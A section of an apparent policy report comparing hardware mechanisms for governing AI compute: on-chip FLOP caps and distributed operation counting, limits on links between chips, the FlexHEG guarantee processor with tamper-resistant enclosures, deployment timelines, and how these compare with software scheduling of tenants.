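Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that NVIDIA's H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory traffic and data sent to other chips. But NVIDIA designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for enforcing a cap against a determined owner. Petrie's alternative design scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block has its own allowance and disrupts the circuits around it when the allowance runs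 out. At fewer than 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of an H100's total. Ansari doubts that such a small block could also protect itself against voltage manipulation and against attackers who infer its secrets from its power use.

Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that a developer could get around caps on individual chips by splitting a task among many chips. Suppose a government wants to prevent training runs above 10^25 operations and caps each chip at 10^21. If a developer spreads a run of 10^25 operations over 20,000 chips, each performs only 5 × 10^20, so no chip halts. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest adding limits on cluster size or a central server that issues licences.

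Petrie and Aarne propose a count that travels with the data, so that it measures the run and not the chip:

1. Each chip starts with empty memory, a new session number and a count of zero.
2. When a chip sends data, it attaches a list of all the chips whose work contributed to that data, with a count for each.
3. The receiving chip merges this list with its own. If a chip appears on both, it keeps the higher count.
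4. The total for any result is the sum of the counts on its list.

Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. A's list now shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, a total of 3,000. If each chip kept only a single total, B would report 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. A list covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, much less than the gigabytes that chips exchange during training.

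A developer could still save a checkpoint, restart the chips with empty lists and load the checkpoint as if it were new data. To prevent this, the chip could require an auditor's signature for any large amount of outside data, or proof that the data already existed some months earlier. Suppose the cap is 10^26 operations and the required age is three months. Reaching 10^27 would take ten runs with nine waits between them, which adds up to more than two years of waiting. The same requirement would also hinder a tenant who moves a checkpoint between accounts, provided that all the accounts use chips with this feature.

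The method fails if a chip outside the system does part of the work and an auditor accepts the result as ordinary data. It also needs an accurate count from each chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest reading the chip's counters, examining its kernels or estimating from its power use, but an owner might be able to distort any of these measurements. Even an accurate cap on training doesn't limit everything that makes a model capable. Ansari points out that developers can improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer each time someone uses it.

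### Limiting the links between chips

Large training runs need thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, so a government could try to limit that exchange instead of the computation. In the "fixed set" proposal that Al Ramiah and colleagues describe, each chip can communicate at full speed only with an approved group. It checks where data is going and slows or blocks anything sent outside the group. Ansari mentions a proposed limit of 1 gigabyte a second for such traffic, compared with the 900 gigabytes a second that an H100's fast links can carry.

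Encryption is one way to enforce the group. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip encrypt everything it sends and give the key only to approved chips, so any other chip would receive data it can't read. They estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links would take about 3% of the chip's computing power, and that encrypting only the traffic to the wider network would take about 0.5%. Dedicated circuits could do the encryption without taking time from the AI job.

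The main weakness is that developers are learning to train with much less communication. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work by Google DeepMind that achieved similar results with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Ansari cites INTELLECT-1, a model whose trainers exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes.

Suppose two approved groups of chips train a model together and can send each other only 1 gigabyte a second. The model has 10 billion parameters of 2 bytes each, so sending one copy takes 20 seconds. The run takes 11 times as long if the groups exchange copies after every two-second training step, but less than 1% longer if they exchange them every 38 minutes. For a model with a trillion parameters, sending one copy takes over half an hour, so the limit would still slow training significantly unless the developer compressed the data or exchanged it less often.

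According to Ansari, nobody has worked out what bandwidth would block the largest training runs while still allowing ordinary scientific computing. Inspectors could impose a rougher limit soon by requiring slow cables between groups of chips, but someone would have to keep checking the cables. Limiting bandwidth between chips also slows an owner's computing without capping the total, because a small cluster can run for longer.

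### FlexHEG

The mechanisms described so far each enforce one rule, and new training methods may make that rule useless. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general system called FlexHEG. It puts the AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that can enforce whatever rules the relevant parties have agreed on. These could include FLOP caps, limits on cluster size or a ban on running outside a certain region.

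In the strongest version, all data and instructions must pass through the guarantee processor before reaching the AI chip. The processor checks this traffic against its rules and can block work that breaks them. It can also sign a statement about the work, for example that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations, without revealing the exact number. Petrie and colleagues treat enforcement as optional because some governments might accept a chip that reports on its use but not one that can block work.

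The parties who set the rules could range from the chip's owner to a group of states. A rule change might need signatures from several of them, as in Petrie's licensing scheme. The processor could also disable the chip if it went three months without a firmware update. This would keep owners from avoiding a new limit by never installing it, but anyone who could block the updates could then stop the chips.

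The guarantee processor could check the AI chip's work instead of trusting it. The developer would declare each operation in advance, and the processor would repeat a random sample and compare the results. If it repeats one operation in a thousand, and a developer lies about 10,000 of a million operations, it will catch ten of the lies on average. Petrie and Aarne think a useful processor would need roughly the computing power of one of the 192 SMs on NVIDIA's Blackwell chip.

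The enclosure has to protect all this from an owner with time and tools. A simple enclosure only shows that someone has opened it, which is enough if inspectors visit and the owner fears being caught. If the owner is willing to break the agreement openly, the enclosure has to disable the chip before the owner can remove the processor. It could do this by releasing a stored electric charge through important circuits or permanently altering thousands of tiny fuses. The sensors need a battery so that they keep working when the owner cuts the power. The enclosure also has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat, and an attacker could try to get in through any opening for air or liquid.

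Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best enclosures available now, but can't estimate what this would cost per chip. Sealing a whole rack would be easier than sealing each chip, but engineers couldn't open it for repairs, and one successful attack would remove the limits on every chip inside. Even a perfect enclosure wouldn't enable the processor to recognise every harmful use. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches software for security flaws, which runs the same computation whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

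### What exists and how long the rest would take

Ansari sorts 20 proposed ways of governing AI hardware by how close they are to use. The table gives some examples.

| Ansari's rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud providers' usage records, rough power monitoring, inspections, export controls |
| Near term, needing engineering but no basic research | Chip registries, location checks by signal delay, limits on cluster size from outside the chip |
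| Needs research and development | FLOP counting on the chip, FlexHEG, off switches in hardware |
| Speculative | Link limits inside the chip, training runs that several parties have to approve cryptographically |

None of the examples in the first row needs a new circuit. The ratings are Ansari's alone and rest on published work, so they may miss progress that chip makers have made in secret. Ansari's paper came out three months before the work on throttling. On the same scale, throttling would probably belong in the third row, because its circuits resemble ones that designers already use but it has run only in a simulator.

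Limits built into the chip would take years to come into wide use. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for research and development, and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. For FlexHEG circuits built into the chip, Petrie and Aarne separately estimate one to four years to add them to all the leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to become too weak for the most advanced AI work. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, or longer if the world's supply of computing power grows more slowly than it has. If chip makers began in January 2027, the two estimates together would put widespread use between late 2030 and the end of 2034.

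Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, before companies finished their biggest data centres. In April 2026, Ansari reported that nobody had yet fabricated a FlexHEG or tested one against physical attack. Governments can require new circuits fairly easily while a handful of companies make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari guesses that this concentration will last until some time between 2032 and 2036, after which a requirement would be harder to impose.

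Adding parts to existing machines could be quicker. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the network card, which handles traffic between servers and can read the accelerator's memory. Amazon already uses its own network cards as a security barrier between customers. But an owner could disconnect an added card more easily than a circuit inside the chip, so the machine would still need a secure enclosure. The card would also miss data that accelerators exchange over their own fast links, unless it found traces of that data in memory.

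Ansari argues that these mechanisms can be useful without being impossible to break. To deter a company, they only have to make cheating cost more than complying. Ansari and Petrie both argue that a state could break into individual chips but probably not into thousands. The attempt could also leave evidence for inspectors. Ansari is more worried that a state could interfere with the chips' design or manufacture, since one hidden flaw could affect an entire production run.

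### Comparison with software scheduling

| | Software scheduling | Throttling | FLOP cap | Link limits | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can disable it | Machine owner, and tenants if it runs in their process | Whoever can block or forge the trigger | Someone who breaks the chip's protection or obtains its keys | The same, or whoever changes the cables | The agreed rule-makers, or someone who breaks the enclosure |
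| What it can observe | Processes, queues, waiting times and deadlines | Nothing without a separate detector | Operations, and possibly which chips contributed | Which chips communicate and how much | Data and instructions entering and leaving the chip |
| How finely it acts | One command or time slice | Several levels of speed, usually for the whole chip | Stops the chip | Sets bandwidth or the size of the group | Can block particular work |
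| Whether it can rank tenants | Yes | Only if tenants have separate SMs | No | No | Possibly, but nobody has designed this |
| How soon it could cover existing chips | Now, where the driver allows it | Never, because it needs a new chip | Years, with added hardware | Soon with cables, never with new circuits | Years, with added hardware |

Circuits in the chip have a clear advantage when the limit is meant to restrain the machine's owner. They could also help against a tenant who takes over the host's operating system, because the limit would still hold after every control on the host had failed. But the operator of an ordinary shared machine would have to wait a long time for this extra protection and would get much coarser control.

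Most of the governance proposals would cap or report what a chip does in total rather than schedule tenants, because a government that wants to limit a company's training runs has no interest in which of the company's programs runs first. MIG separates tenants in hardware, but the machine's owner decides how to divide the chip.

A guarantee processor could in principle delay one tenant's commands in favour of another's, because all commands would pass through it. However, the host would normally supply the information about which tenant sent each command, so an owner who wanted to favour a tenant could relabel that tenant's work. If the owner is honest and only the tenants are hostile, the privileged driver can already enforce the tenants' priorities on a GPU that supports context switches.

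When a single tenant has a whole machine and the only limit is a compute budget, either a cluster scheduler or the chip itself can stop the job when the budget runs out. On a shared chip, a cap alone can also stop tenants that have used little of the budget. Suppose a chip with a peak rate of 10^15 operations a second has an allowance of 1.7 × 10^19 operations a day. A training job running at 40% of the peak rate uses this up in about 12 hours. The chip then halts, which also stops a chat service on the same chip for the rest of the day. To prevent this, the operator has to divide the allowance between the tenants with a scheduler on the host.
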